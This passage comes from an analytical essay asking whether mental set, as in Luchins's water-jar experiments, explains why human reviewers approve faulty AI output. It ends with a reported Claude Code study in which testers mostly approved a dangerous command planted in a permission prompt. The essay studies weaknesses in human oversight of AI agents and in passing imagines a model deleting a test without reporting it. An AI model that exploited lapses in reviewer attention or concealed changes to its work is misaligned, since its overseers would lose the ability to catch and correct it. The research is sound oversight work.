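and a reduction of 55% means that w = 0.45 × u. Even if everyone without the warning had used the long method, only 45% of the warned group would have done so. A true reduction of 55% therefore implies that more than half of the warned group avoided the long method. The reverse does not follow. If the share of long solutions fell from 77% to 49%, most people would have avoided the long method, but the reduction would be only 36%.

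The 77% is the share that Shulman reports for unwarned college freshmen on the first two critical problems. With that as a starting point, "55 percent" could mean three quite different results:

| What "55 percent" might mean | Long solutions without warning | Long solutions with warning | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share fell by 55% of its original size | 77% | 35% | 55% |
| The share fell by 55 percentage points | 77% | 22% | 71% |
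| 55% of the warned group used the simple method and the rest used the long one | 77% | 45% | 42% |

The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that the warning helped considerably but left a substantial minority, perhaps a third, still using the long method. They don't support a more exact figure because neither gives the size of the warned group or the rate for a comparable unwarned group, and the 77% found among freshmen may not apply to schoolchildren. The resource-rational model of Binz and Schulz also covers Luchins's instruction to pay more attention.

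Despite the 55 percent figure, Luchins and Edith Luchins call their earlier attempts to prevent or weaken the habit "on the whole" quite ineffective in the opening of their 1950 paper, which Psychology Software Tools reprints. They were judging several measures together, and the warning may have been one of the better ones.

### Why it helped only in part

The warning could help a pupil only if the pupil understood that it was about the problems, searched for another method, and found one. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, to use an invented figure, all three would succeed in about 51% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A warning can therefore fail for about half of the people who need it even when no single step is very hard.

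The misreadings show that the first step could fail, and the second can fail when people are hurried. In one of Luchins's speed tests, the experimenters told 98 elementary-school pupils that their grades depended on their results and that the principal would see them. Only three solved the extinction problem, and only two used the direct method on the critical problems. College students did little better under time pressure, even though the experimenters had told them beforehand to avoid the children's mistakes by using the direct method.

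A person who does search may still search in the wrong place. Bilalić and colleagues found that chess players' eyes kept returning to the familiar solution while the players believed they were looking for another. Something similar happens with the jar problems. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a study of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder, cites think-aloud recordings in which solvers who wanted an alternative kept starting with the wrong element of the problem. The long method begins by filling jar B, and the simple one never uses that jar, so someone who heeds "Don't be blind" but starts with jar B again is no closer to the simple method.

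Shulman discusses an idea from the learning theorist Ernest Hilgard that fits this pattern. Hilgard called a learner's first attempts at a problem "provisional tries", which success or failure then confirms or refutes. Once a response is overlearned, the learner stops trying things out unless something dramatic restarts the search. A warning might do that, but the learner would still need to know where to look.

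### A hint as well as a warning

The timing of "Don't be blind" was also a clue. An experimenter who interrupts a test to give a warning presumably has a reason, so an alert pupil could infer that the next problem was different in some way.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this could matter:

odds of a shortcut after the warning = odds before × P(warning if a shortcut is next) / P(warning if no shortcut is next)

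Suppose that after five set problems a pupil thinks there is a 5% chance that the next problem has a shortcut, which is odds of 1 to 19. If an experimenter is 20 times as likely to give the warning before a problem with a shortcut as before one without, the warning raises the odds to 20 to 19, or a chance of about 51%, and searching becomes worthwhile. If the same warning appeared above every problem, it would be equally likely in both cases, so the chance would stay at 5%.

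A reviewer of AI work normally gets the second kind of warning, because the person who writes it does not know which output is faulty and so cannot flag it. Luchins's result may therefore overstate what a permanent reminder would achieve, even with the same wording.

In his experiment, all five problems after the warning had a simple solution, so no pupil searched for one that didn't exist. The experiment could therefore measure how much the warning helped, but not how much time it would waste when there was nothing to find. Most of the outputs a reviewer checks have no fault. If 2% of outputs are faulty and a warning makes the reviewer spend 30 more seconds on each output, that adds 25 minutes of review for every faulty output, and the reviewer may still miss the fault.

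Luchins could have measured any time lost to the warning by placing more set problems after it and timing the pupils. Even then, the jar task would not show another risk of warnings, which is that a suspicious reviewer may reject sound work and never find out that it was sound. A pupil can easily drop a mistaken suspicion because subtraction shows whether A − C gives the target.

### The attempts at prevention in 1950

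According to Shulman, Luchins believed that special factors in the situation produced the effect, rather than a general human tendency. If so, a different situation should prevent it. For this reason, Luchins and Edith Luchins switched to real jars and fluid in their 1950 paper, *New Experimental Attempts at Preventing Mechanization in Problem Solving*.

Switching to real jars should have favoured the simple method. B − A − 2C is one line of arithmetic on paper, but with real jars it takes one filling, three pourings and an emptying. The simple method takes one filling and one pouring, or two fillings. The subjects could also see and handle the jars they were ignoring.

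The habit still largely survived. Luchins and Luchins blamed their subjects' attitudes to arithmetic. On that account, people still treated the jars as a school exercise, in which the pupil learns a procedure and repeats it. That is plausible, although "attitudes" can explain almost any failure after the fact. In Shulman's mirror mazes, students took the long path even though it was far more laborious. This suggests a simpler explanation, that people keep to a habit, even a laborious one, when they have not noticed an alternative.

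### Explaining the effect to people

In *Einstellung*, Lane and Jensen (1993) tested a fuller warning than the vague "Don't be blind". They gave 24 people a run of set problems followed by an extinction problem that would normally be easy. Eight people went straight on to the easy problem. An unexpected event interrupted another eight. A message interrupted the last eight, explaining that solving a series of harder problems can stop people from solving an easy one.

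The people who read the explanation were three times as likely to solve the problem as those in the other two conditions. Four other people, who were given no set problems, all solved it by the third trial, so it was easy for an unpractised person.

The plain interruption is the most useful part of the design because it tests whether any break in the routine is enough to restart a search, as Hilgard's remark about dramatic events might suggest. The interruption did not help, which suggests that the content of the message mattered. But groups of eight are very small. A ratio of three to one could mean six solvers against two, for instance, and an exact test on those counts gives p = 0.13. If the other two conditions had two solvers each, combining them gives a comparison of 6 of 8 against 4 of 16, with p = 0.03. The explanation also came directly before the extinction problem, so it served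 as a hint, as Luchins's warning did.

In a doctoral dissertation at Albany, *Two text-based interventions on rigid problem solving in the water jugs test*, Wind (2013) removed that advantage. Before starting a computer version of the jar task, some of the 76 participants read a definition of the Einstellung effect or a passage in which the main character encounters it. Wind presented this material as a reading test. The groups did not differ reliably on any measure of success on the jars. Sex, age and experience with puzzles made no difference either.

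The text was disguised as a reading test, which may explain some of the failure, because participants had little reason to apply it to the next task. With 76 people divided among several groups, the study could also easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the participants had read about this error before they made it, and the task was the kind Luchins used to study it.

### Showing people their own fixation

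Neroni and Crilly suspected that warnings fail because people accept that an error is common but assume it happens to others. Their model was a 2002 experiment by Sagarin and colleagues on deceptive advertising. People became more resistant to later unethical advertisements when they were given evidence that one had fooled them, but not when they were only asked to consider that it might have.

Neroni and Crilly adapted this design to study mental set. They recruited 168 university students aged 18 to 30 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups.

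The first group solved five jar problems that needed B − A − 2C and then a critical problem that could also be solved with A + C. The researchers showed them their answer to the critical problem and asked whether they had noticed the simpler solution. They told those who had missed it that this was probably a fixation effect, and told the few who had found it that many people do not. Everyone in this group then read a fuller explanation with examples from everyday life.

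The second group received the same explanation in a lecture, including a description of the jar task and its typical results. They had to answer five multiple-choice questions correctly before continuing. The control group worked out sums with the formula B − A − 2C and heard nothing about fixation. The researchers asked all three groups to keep what they had learned in mind.

All the participants then did a different task. In each problem, they had to spell out a series of words by tracing a path through a grid of 36 letters, from the top right corner to the bottom left. The instructions asked everyone to find the shortest solution. In six set problems, only one path, of ten letters, worked. The seventh, a critical problem, could be solved by that path or by a shorter one of six letters. In the eighth, an extinction problem, only the short path made sense.

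The researchers excluded 59 people who had not completed the activities properly, which left 109.

| Group | People | Kept to the long path on the critical problem | Solved the extinction problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown their own result | 36 | 72.22% | 33.33% |
| Warned by lecture | 35 | 94.29% | 25.71% |
| Control | 38 | 92.10% | 18.42% |

The lecture made no detectable difference. Of the 35 people who had heard it, 33 took the long path, compared with 35 of the 38 controls. Given the size of the groups, the lecture might have helped up to about 12 people in a hundred, but an effect as large as the one Luchins's warning seems to have had is very unlikely. Everyone who heard the lecture could describe the trap in the quiz, so the result can't be explained by their not having read or understood the material.

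Seeing their own result did help people, although 26 of the 36 still took the long path. Their advantage over the controls was about 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2 to 37. Exclusions after random assignment removed 35% of the people recruited, and Neroni and Crilly do not say how many came from each group. This adds some doubt, because if careless people were more likely to drop out of the group with the jar problems, those who remained would have done better anyway.

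The results are less encouraging on the extinction problem, which most resembles a faulty AI output. People who had seen their own fixation succeeded most often, at 12 of 36, but the differences between the groups could easily have arisen by chance. Those 12 took an average of 11 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for the successful people in the warned group and 29 in the control group. That comparison rests on only 28 people and excludes everyone who failed the problem.

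It is also uncertain whether a sense of personal vulnerability caused the benefit. When the researchers later asked people how often they experienced fixation in their lives, the group that had seen its own result and the group that had heard the lecture gave similar answers, most commonly once a day. The demonstration had apparently not convinced people that they were unusually prone to fixation. But the first group had practiced on a puzzle series that ended in a trick, and may have learned to expect another. To distinguish between these explanations, the study could have included another group that solved the same jar problems and saw the simpler answer without any mention of fixation.

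People's opinions of the treatments were a poor guide to whether the treatments worked. The lecture had no measurable effect, yet 63% of those who heard it believed that knowing about other people's vulnerability could help them avoid fixation in future. In the group that had seen its own result, 94% thought that knowing about their own vulnerability could help.

### Warnings to designers

Designers have a similar problem called design fixation. People who see an example before they start tend to copy its features, including its flaws, into their own designs. Design fixation is related to mental set but distinct from it, since a single example can cause it without any run of successful practice. But more experiments have tested warnings against design fixation, and Neroni and Crilly review them.

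The clearest disagreement is between two experiments that gave similar instructions. Jansson and Smith (1991), who first studied design fixation experimentally, told participants to avoid specific problematic features of the examples, but this did not reduce copying of those features. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) asked people to avoid the negative features of the example solutions, and the examples no longer had an effect. Perttula and Sipilä (2007) told people plainly not to reproduce the examples and, like Jansson and Smith, found no benefit.

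Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) used a more general warning. They told one group, "We have found that examples like those you examined restrict people's creativity", and asked them not to let this happen. The group's ideas resembled the examples as much as the ideas of people who had received no warning did.

The failures are surprising because an instruction to leave out a named feature looks easy to follow. People may carry over the feature without recognising it, because it looks different in their own design. Alternatively, mentioning the feature may keep it in their minds. The reported results do not show which explanation is correct, and neither explains why the instruction worked in Chrysikou and Weisberg's study.

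### Specificity, timing and experience

The results might be mixed because the experiments differed in how specific the warning was, when it came, and whether people had experienced the error themselves.

| Experiment | Message | When it came | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luchins, schoolchildren | "Don't be blind" | After the set problems | Large but partial benefit |
| Luchins, college speed test | Use the direct method | Before the series | Habit persisted |
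| Lane and Jensen | Explanation of the effect | After the set problems | Three times as likely to succeed |
| Wind | Definition or story | Before the set problems | No reliable benefit |
| Neroni and Crilly, lecture | Explanation and quiz | Before the set problems | No detectable benefit |
| Neroni and Crilly, own result | Explanation after falling into a trap | Before the set problems | Modest benefit on the critical problem |
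| Smith, Ward and Schumacher | Examples restrict creativity | After the examples | No benefit |
| Jansson and Smith | Avoid particular features | With the example | No benefit |
| Chrysikou and Weisberg | Avoid negative features | With the example | Effect removed |

Specific and general instructions both had mixed results. Among the specific ones, Chrysikou and Weisberg's worked, but Jansson and Smith's and the one in the college speed test did not. Among the general ones, "Don't be blind" worked, but a thorough lecture did not. An accurate specific warning has the advantage that it helps people know where to look, but it can cover only the errors its author foresaw.

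Timing explains the results better. In the puzzle experiments, the two verbal warnings that helped came after the set problems, just before the test, while the three given before the series did not help. One reason could be the hint discussed above. Another is that working through set problems may weaken a warning's effect. Someone who left Neroni and Crilly's lecture determined to look for a short path would have searched six mazes without finding one, and by the seventh would have learned that looking was useless. A reviewer who takes a training course and then meets 49 sound outputs for each faulty one has that experience many more times.

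This pattern comes from only a handful of experiments, which also differ in other ways, including the subjects' ages, the time pressure and the puzzles. Outside the puzzle experiments, Smith, Ward and Schumacher's warning is an exception, because it came after the examples and still failed. A direct test would give the same warning to some people before the set problems and to others after them.

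Experience explains the one case that timing does not, in which some people who had seen their own fixation still found the short path after six set problems. Shulman's students are a more striking example, since almost none of them fell back into the habit when they traced his mazes a second time. But they were repeating the same task and knew where a short path might open. Neroni and Crilly's participants had to apply a lesson about jars to a puzzle with letters, and fewer than three in ten managed it. Much of what people learn from being caught once may apply only to the task in which it happened.

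Experience alone also does not seem to be enough. Most of Luchins's college freshmen, who had experienced the failure without having it explained, went back to the long method straight after the extinction problem. Neroni and Crilly's lecture group heard the explanation but did not experience the failure. The people who improved had both, which fits the recommendation in *How to Guard Against Fixation*, the journal version of their experiment, that a demonstration could replace or accompany a general warning.

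How long the benefit lasts is unknown. Neroni and Crilly's experiment took about 40 minutes, with one task straight after the other. They suggest that if the benefit is short-lived, people may need a new demonstration at the start of every working session. They also note that such closed puzzles may resemble some technical work, such as writing software, but this has not yet been shown. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) notes that most attempts to overcome mental set have used abstract laboratory tasks such as water jars and anagrams. None of these tasks involved reviewing someone else's answer.

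## Whether approving is like solving

The case for extending Luchins's findings to reviewers rests on four premises:

1. Approving many similar outputs forms a mental set.
2. A new output that looks like the earlier ones triggers the set.
3. Once triggered, the set draws attention away from the features that would reveal a fault.
4. The reviewer therefore accepts faulty outputs that look familiar.

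The last premise needs a comparison, because some faults are so hard to see that a fresh reviewer would miss them too. The argument works only if the reviewer would have caught the same fault before the run of approvals, or in an output that looked different.

### What a reviewer practises

A reviewer may practise a method, as people solving the water-jar problems do. Suppose a programmer checks forty code changes by reading the summary, confirming that the tests pass and skimming the changed lines. This routine will miss a fault elsewhere, such as a test that the model deleted without reporting it. The programmer is then much like a subject who tries B − A − 2C on a problem that the formula cannot solve.

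Another reviewer may practise only the response "approve" until it becomes fast and automatic. This reviewer has no method that could block a better one. The two reviewers could have identical approval records.

Approving also demands less than solving. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers who work on unfamiliar code without AI have to understand it, or their changes will probably fail. Programmers who review an AI-generated change that has already passed automated tests face no such check, and may approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. Even someone who solves jar problems mechanically has to read the numbers and subtract. A reviewer can approve forty outputs without reading any of them, and so without practising any way of examining them.

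Long runs of one task do not always change how people do it. In *Mixing it up*, Wolfe, Hong and colleagues (2025) had people look for targets among other items on a screen, either in blocks of one kind of search or with four kinds mixed together. Across five experiments, mixing did not qualitatively change how people searched. In the first, 36 people did 100 searches of each kind in blocks and then 400 mixed searches. They were faster at the three harder kinds of search when the kinds were mixed, probably because they had learned from the first 400 searches.

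This is some evidence against the first premise, since a uniform run did not by itself produce a distinctive way of looking. But half of the displays in that experiment contained a target, so people did not get the repeated practice at giving the same answer that a reviewer of a reliable system gets.

### Whether resemblance triggers the habit

The best evidence for the second premise comes from a short conference abstract. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, had people switch between two search tasks. The target appeared in 10%, 50% or 90% of displays in the first task, depending on the condition, and always in 50% in the second. The target's frequency in the first task affected performance in the second when both used the same items, but not when the items differed. Further tests indicated that the items' overall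 similarity mattered more than whether the two targets shared a feature.

An expectation formed on one set of items can therefore carry over to similar-looking items. However, participants carried over an expectation about how often targets appear, not a method of searching. The abstract supports the idea that appearance can trigger a habit, but not that the habit is a mental set.

This kind of trigger has many chances to operate when people review AI output. Spinellis argues that because language models generate likely continuations of text, the code they produce looks plausible even when it is faulty. Human programmers make many kinds of mistakes, and a reviewer who thinks differently may notice them. If Spinellis is right, faulty and sound AI outputs will often look alike. But that would also make the faults harder for every reviewer to see, including those who have never approved an output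 before.

### What the reviewer fails to see

The eye movements of chess players support the third premise for people searching for a solution. For people judging what is in front of them, Bilalić and colleagues cite a 1949 experiment by Bruner and Postman in which people briefly saw playing cards with the colours reversed. Even when a card was visible for a full second, people often reported a black three of hearts as a red one. Although they had no problem to solve, they knew what a three of hearts looks like and reported what they expected.

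The reversed cards resemble a faulty output in a familiar format, but people had learned the colours over years of seeing ordinary cards, which is far more practice than a reviewer gets from forty approvals. Bilalić and colleagues propose that one attentional mechanism underlies many such errors, but say that future research must establish whether it does.

Looking for one thing can also make people miss something important. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, about half of the people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, explain a similar failure among radiologists, who missed a gorilla that researchers had inserted into a lung scan. Looking for small white nodules would have guided the radiologists' attention towards small white things and away from the gorilla.

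*Normal blindness* also describes a task in which people searched for specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and for any member of a category, such as any animal. They missed many more of the category targets, especially when they had to look for both types at once. A reviewer usually has to look for anything wrong, which is a very broad category. Reviewers may therefore miss faults because their instructions are vague, regardless of what they have approved before.

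### Which jar problem a faulty output resembles

The practised method still works on a critical problem. The equivalent for a reviewer would be approving code that works but could have been simpler, which is not a false acceptance.

A faulty output is closer to the extinction problem, where the practised response fails. This weakens the case for the fourth premise, because practised subjects often do much better on extinction problems. Crooks and McNeil's students seldom failed extinction problems until they had solved twenty or more set problems. Sheridan and Reingold found that chess experts likewise avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder.

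In another respect, the extinction problem is easier than reviewing a faulty output, because subjects can see from the arithmetic that the practised method has failed. A reviewer who approves a faulty output gets no such sign, since the screen moves on to the next output just as it does after a sound one. The students who drew straight through a barrier in Shulman's mazes without noticing it may therefore be a better model of a false acceptance than the jar subjects who got stuck.

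Reviewers can also notice a fault without acting on it. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) disagreed with 44% of the errors planted in AI ratings of teaching videos but seldom changed their own ratings. The attentional account does not explain false acceptances in which the reviewer sees a problem and approves anyway.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Counting approvals cannot test any of the four premises. If 5 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time and catches none of the faults.

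A more careful reviewer can look worse by the same measure:

| Reviewer | Faults caught | Sound outputs rejected | Approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 5 | 0 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Rejects five outputs at random | probably 0 of 5 | probably 5 | 99.5% | about 99.0% |
| Checks carefully but imperfectly | 4 of 5 | 10 | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Makes no mistakes | 5 of 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 100% |

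The perfect reviewer and the one who rejects at random have the same approval rate. The random reviewer has about a 97.5% chance of catching none of the faults. The careful reviewer makes more mistakes in total than the one who never looks, but most are unnecessary rejections, which may do little harm.

Professional screeners often look for problems this rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that screening mammography in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

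A rising approval rate is also weak evidence of a mental set, because the AI system may have improved. Even the catch rate is hard to estimate from ordinary work. A reviewer who catches four of five faults has an observed catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%.

### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which could produce false acceptances without any mental set. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

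Wolfe and his co-authors suggested that people who keep correctly answering "absent" start to give up searching sooner. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of the participants could reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next display.

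| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When people could correct their responses, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically reliable. The experimenters had warned everyone that tools would be rare and that they should resist responding "absent" automatically, but people still missed tools. Among those who could not correct themselves, responses leading up to a miss were on average 231 milliseconds faster than those leading up to a detection.

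Fleck and Mitroff's participants had practised a response, as a reviewer who only presses "approve" does. Many of them realised within moments that they had seen the tool, so they had not been blinded to it. If a mental set were the cause, a chance to take back the answer should help much less, because a person who never noticed the fault has nothing to correct. The comparison with reviewers is limited, though, because the searches took less than three seconds on average, while a code review may take many minutes.

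Rarity can also change how much evidence people want before they report a target. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates a person's ability to tell targets from other items (sensitivity) from the amount of evidence they require before saying "yes" (the criterion). For a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low, the best rule is to reject an output when

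P(evidence | faulty) / P(evidence | sound) > (1 − b)/b × (cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a false acceptance)

where b is the base rate of faults. Suppose that outputs vary in how suspicious they look, following a normal distribution, and that faulty ones look two standard deviations more suspicious on average. The rule then gives these results:

| Base rate of faults | Cost of a false acceptance relative to a wrong rejection | Faults missed | Sound outputs rejected |
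|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | equal | 54% | 2% |
| 2% | equal | 83% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 49 times as high | 16% | 16% |

The reviewer's ability to recognise a fault is the same in every row. When 2% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer who considers false acceptances and false rejections equally bad should let most faults through, even without any habit or blindness. This policy is wrong only if false acceptances are worse than false rejections, as they usually are when the fault is serious.

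*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 experimental comparisons from 29 publications and found a shift of this kind. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80, where 0.8 counts as large), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Professional screeners and novices did not differ reliably.

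A mental set should look different from a stricter criterion in such data. If reviewers stop examining the part of an output that contains the fault, they don't see the evidence of it, so their sensitivity to that fault should fall. A stricter criterion for rejecting output also reduces wrong rejections, whereas neglecting part of the output doesn't necessarily do so.

The effect of rarity also depends more on feedback than a mental set does. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every display whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Many reviewers get no feedback unless something goes wrong, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect of rarity on them. A mental set needs no feedback of this kind, since someone solving a jar problem can see that the method works.

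Some kinds of target can also be rare even when targets in general are not. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), by Mitroff and Biggs, reports a strong relationship between how often an item appeared and how often people found it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a search game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer could thus catch common coding mistakes and miss an unusual one, however familiar the output looked. If a mental set is the cause, the output's familiarity should affect detection even when the fault is the same.

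### Other explanations for a false acceptance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It doesn't require a run of earlier approvals, so it can affect the first output a person reviews. If automation bias is at work, people should also check an output less when they believe a machine produced it than when they believe a colleague did. A mental set should produce no such difference if the outputs look the same and the reviewer has approved equally many from each source.

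Researchers can measure automation bias by asking people for a judgement before they see the machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement. If a reviewer makes no independent judgement first, there is nothing to compare the final decision with.

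Anchoring is the pull of a value seen first on the judgement made afterwards. Its size depends on the value, which gives it a distinctive measure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI system suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 45%, the weight is 15/30, or 0.5. Anchoring predicts that a suggestion of 80% would have pulled the final estimate higher. The mental set account makes no such prediction, because a mental set concerns how the person examines the image, not which number they saw. A positive weight doesn't prove an error, because, as Rosbach and colleagues note, moving halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice is generally reasonable.

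Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. It fits permission prompts especially well because the same box keeps appearing and nothing bad follows. If habituation is the cause, a new colour or sound for the box should revive the response even when the command looks like all the earlier ones, whereas a mental set tied to the command should persist. A pause should also help a habituated person. In Lane and Jensen's small jar experiment, a plain interruption did not help, which fits a mental set better than habituation.

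Complacent reviewers check too little because they trust the system to be reliable. If they learned that an update had made it less reliable, they would probably check all its outputs more carefully. Reviewers with a mental set might try to do the same but repeat their usual routine and miss the same part of the output as before.

However, checking little is not always complacent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a case in which each check takes 3 minutes, a complete check takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes 10 hours. A complete check saves time on average only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts contain an error. The experiment used an AI model as the reviewer, and the model checked more when it learned that errors were more common, though its checking did not exactly match the calculation. A human reviewer who behaved this way would be saving effort deliberately,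 in response to the stated error rate rather than the look of the draft.

Fatigue and wandering attention should make reviewers worse at checking all outputs, familiar or not, and rest should help. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

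People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, the rarity of the target explained little more once the researchers accounted for mind wandering. They still concluded that rarity probably also has a direct effect, because some of the comparisons were close and earlier evidence for such an effect is strong. The experiment didn't control when people's minds wandered, so it can't show conclusively that wandering caused the misses.

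Response times may help distinguish these explanations. People took longer to decide that a display contained no target when their minds wandered, whereas Fleck and Mitroff's participants sped up before a miss. A reviewer who approves faster and faster is probably repeating a practised response, while one who becomes slow and erratic may be thinking about something else. A mental set could occur at either speed, because a reviewer can spend a long time on the wrong part of an output.

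### An experiment that would isolate the set

An experiment could separate a mental set from most of these rival explanations by varying what reviewers approve beforehand while keeping the fault the same. Suppose reviewers check AI summaries of invoices. Each summary lists a supplier, date, amount, currency and account number, and reviewers can click any entry to see the original. Their clicks record which entries they examine. The fault is always one wrong digit in the account number.

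The reviewers begin with twenty summaries, ten in each of two layouts, with one faulty summary in each ten. The experimenter then explains the answers and says truthfully that faults are equally common in both layouts. Next, every reviewer gets forty sound summaries. Half of the reviewers get a uniform run, in which all forty use one of the two original layouts. The other half get a varied run, in which the forty are spread over eight layouts, including the one used in the uniform run. The other original layout does not appear in either run.

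The next summary contains the fault. It uses either the familiar layout or the one that was absent from the run, so there are four groups. Every group has seen the same number of outputs and the same number of faults, and has spent about the same time on the task. The experimenter gives no feedback during the run. With invented catch rates, a mental set might produce this result:

| Run of approvals | Fault in the familiar layout | Fault in the absent layout | Difference |
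|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Varied | 75% | 80% | 5 points |

The effect of the uniform run is the difference between the two differences, 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. If rare faults, fatigue or general trust in AI fully explained the result, catch rates might be low in all four groups, but the two differences should be about equal. Swapping the two layouts for half of the reviewers would rule out the explanation that one layout is easier to read.

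Keeping the overall base rate equal is not enough, because Son and colleagues' result suggests that people may learn a separate fault rate for each appearance. A reviewer who has just seen forty sound summaries in one layout has some reason to consider that layout safe. The opening summaries and the experimenter's statement are meant to counter this, but people can draw conclusions from recent experience as well as from what they are told. Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) examined this distinction in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*. The experimenter should therefore also ask reviewers afterwards how common they thought faults were in each layout. If those who missed the fault thought the familiar layout was safer, expectation could explain the result.

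Novelty is harder to rule out. A layout that breaks a uniform run may restore the attention of a reviewer who had merely become habituated, which would produce the same pattern in the table. Another group could see the fault in the familiar layout with a bright border around it. If the border raised the catch rate as much as the absent layout did, novelty alone would be enough to explain the pattern. A further group could see a sound summary in the absent layout, to test whether an unexpected appearance simply makes reviewers reject more often.

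Reviewers' clicks would provide the most direct evidence. If reviewers are tired, complacent or habituated, they should open fewer entries of every kind as the run goes on. If they have developed a mental set, they should keep opening some entries, such as the amount, but stop opening others, such as the account number, until the layout changes. Reviewers who open no entries have practised only giving the response.

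The experiment would have to be large because each reviewer can judge only one faulty summary after the run. Catching a fault may change how the person checks everything that follows. The experiment would need about 260 reviewers in each of the four main groups, or more than 1,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point effect with the catch rates above.

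## What happens when people review AI work repeatedly

Nobody appears to have run that experiment. The closest study, of similar size, put a single dangerous request into a series of ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports it as part of the company's case for replacing most human approvals with an automated check.

### One dangerous command per session

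Claude Code is a tool that lets Anthropic's AI model, Claude, write and run code on a user's computer. In manual mode, the user gets a permission prompt before Claude takes certain actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use the tool in a test environment. They knew the study was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

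Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

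| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those that it missed. Some dangerous commands were apparently harder for both people and the software to recognise, so habit may not be the reason a tester misses one.

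Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused during the experiment, or how many auto mode blocked. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100% on this test, so without those counts readers can't separate the testers' ability to recognise danger from their willingness to refuse.

### What could explain the decline

About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. A mental set that grew over the session could explain the further fall of 12 percentage points in detection, but it could explain early misses only if those testers had already approved a few prompts. A few prompts might have been enough, since one set problem produced most of the drop on Crooks and McNeil's critical jar problems. To test whether a set contributed to the early misses, Anthropic would have needed a group whose first prompt was the dangerous one,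 and even those testers might have brought a habit from their own work.

The decline is probably not due to chance. Anthropic does not report group sizes, but if 100 testers had reached 50 prompts and five had blocked the command, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2% to 11%, well below the early rate.

A more serious problem is that each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic says the swap came partway through the session, but not whether the point was chosen at random. If the experimenters made the swap after a fixed time, testers who clicked through prompts without reading them would have seen more prompts by then. The group with 50 or more would therefore contain a larger share of careless people.

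An invented example shows that this alone could produce the published figures. Suppose careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands, careless ones catch 3%, and nobody becomes less attentive during the session. If 80% of the early group are careful, its catch rate is 16.6%. If only 10% of the late group are careful, its rate is 4.7%.

If the position was random, the decline would be better evidence of a change within people, but that change could have several causes. Testers may have grown tired, hurried to finish, or become habituated to the prompt. They may also have reasonably learned that the commands in this environment were safe. For example, a tester who starts out expecting one bad command in 20, and gives that expectation the weight of 20 observations, should expect one in 70 after 50 harmless prompts.

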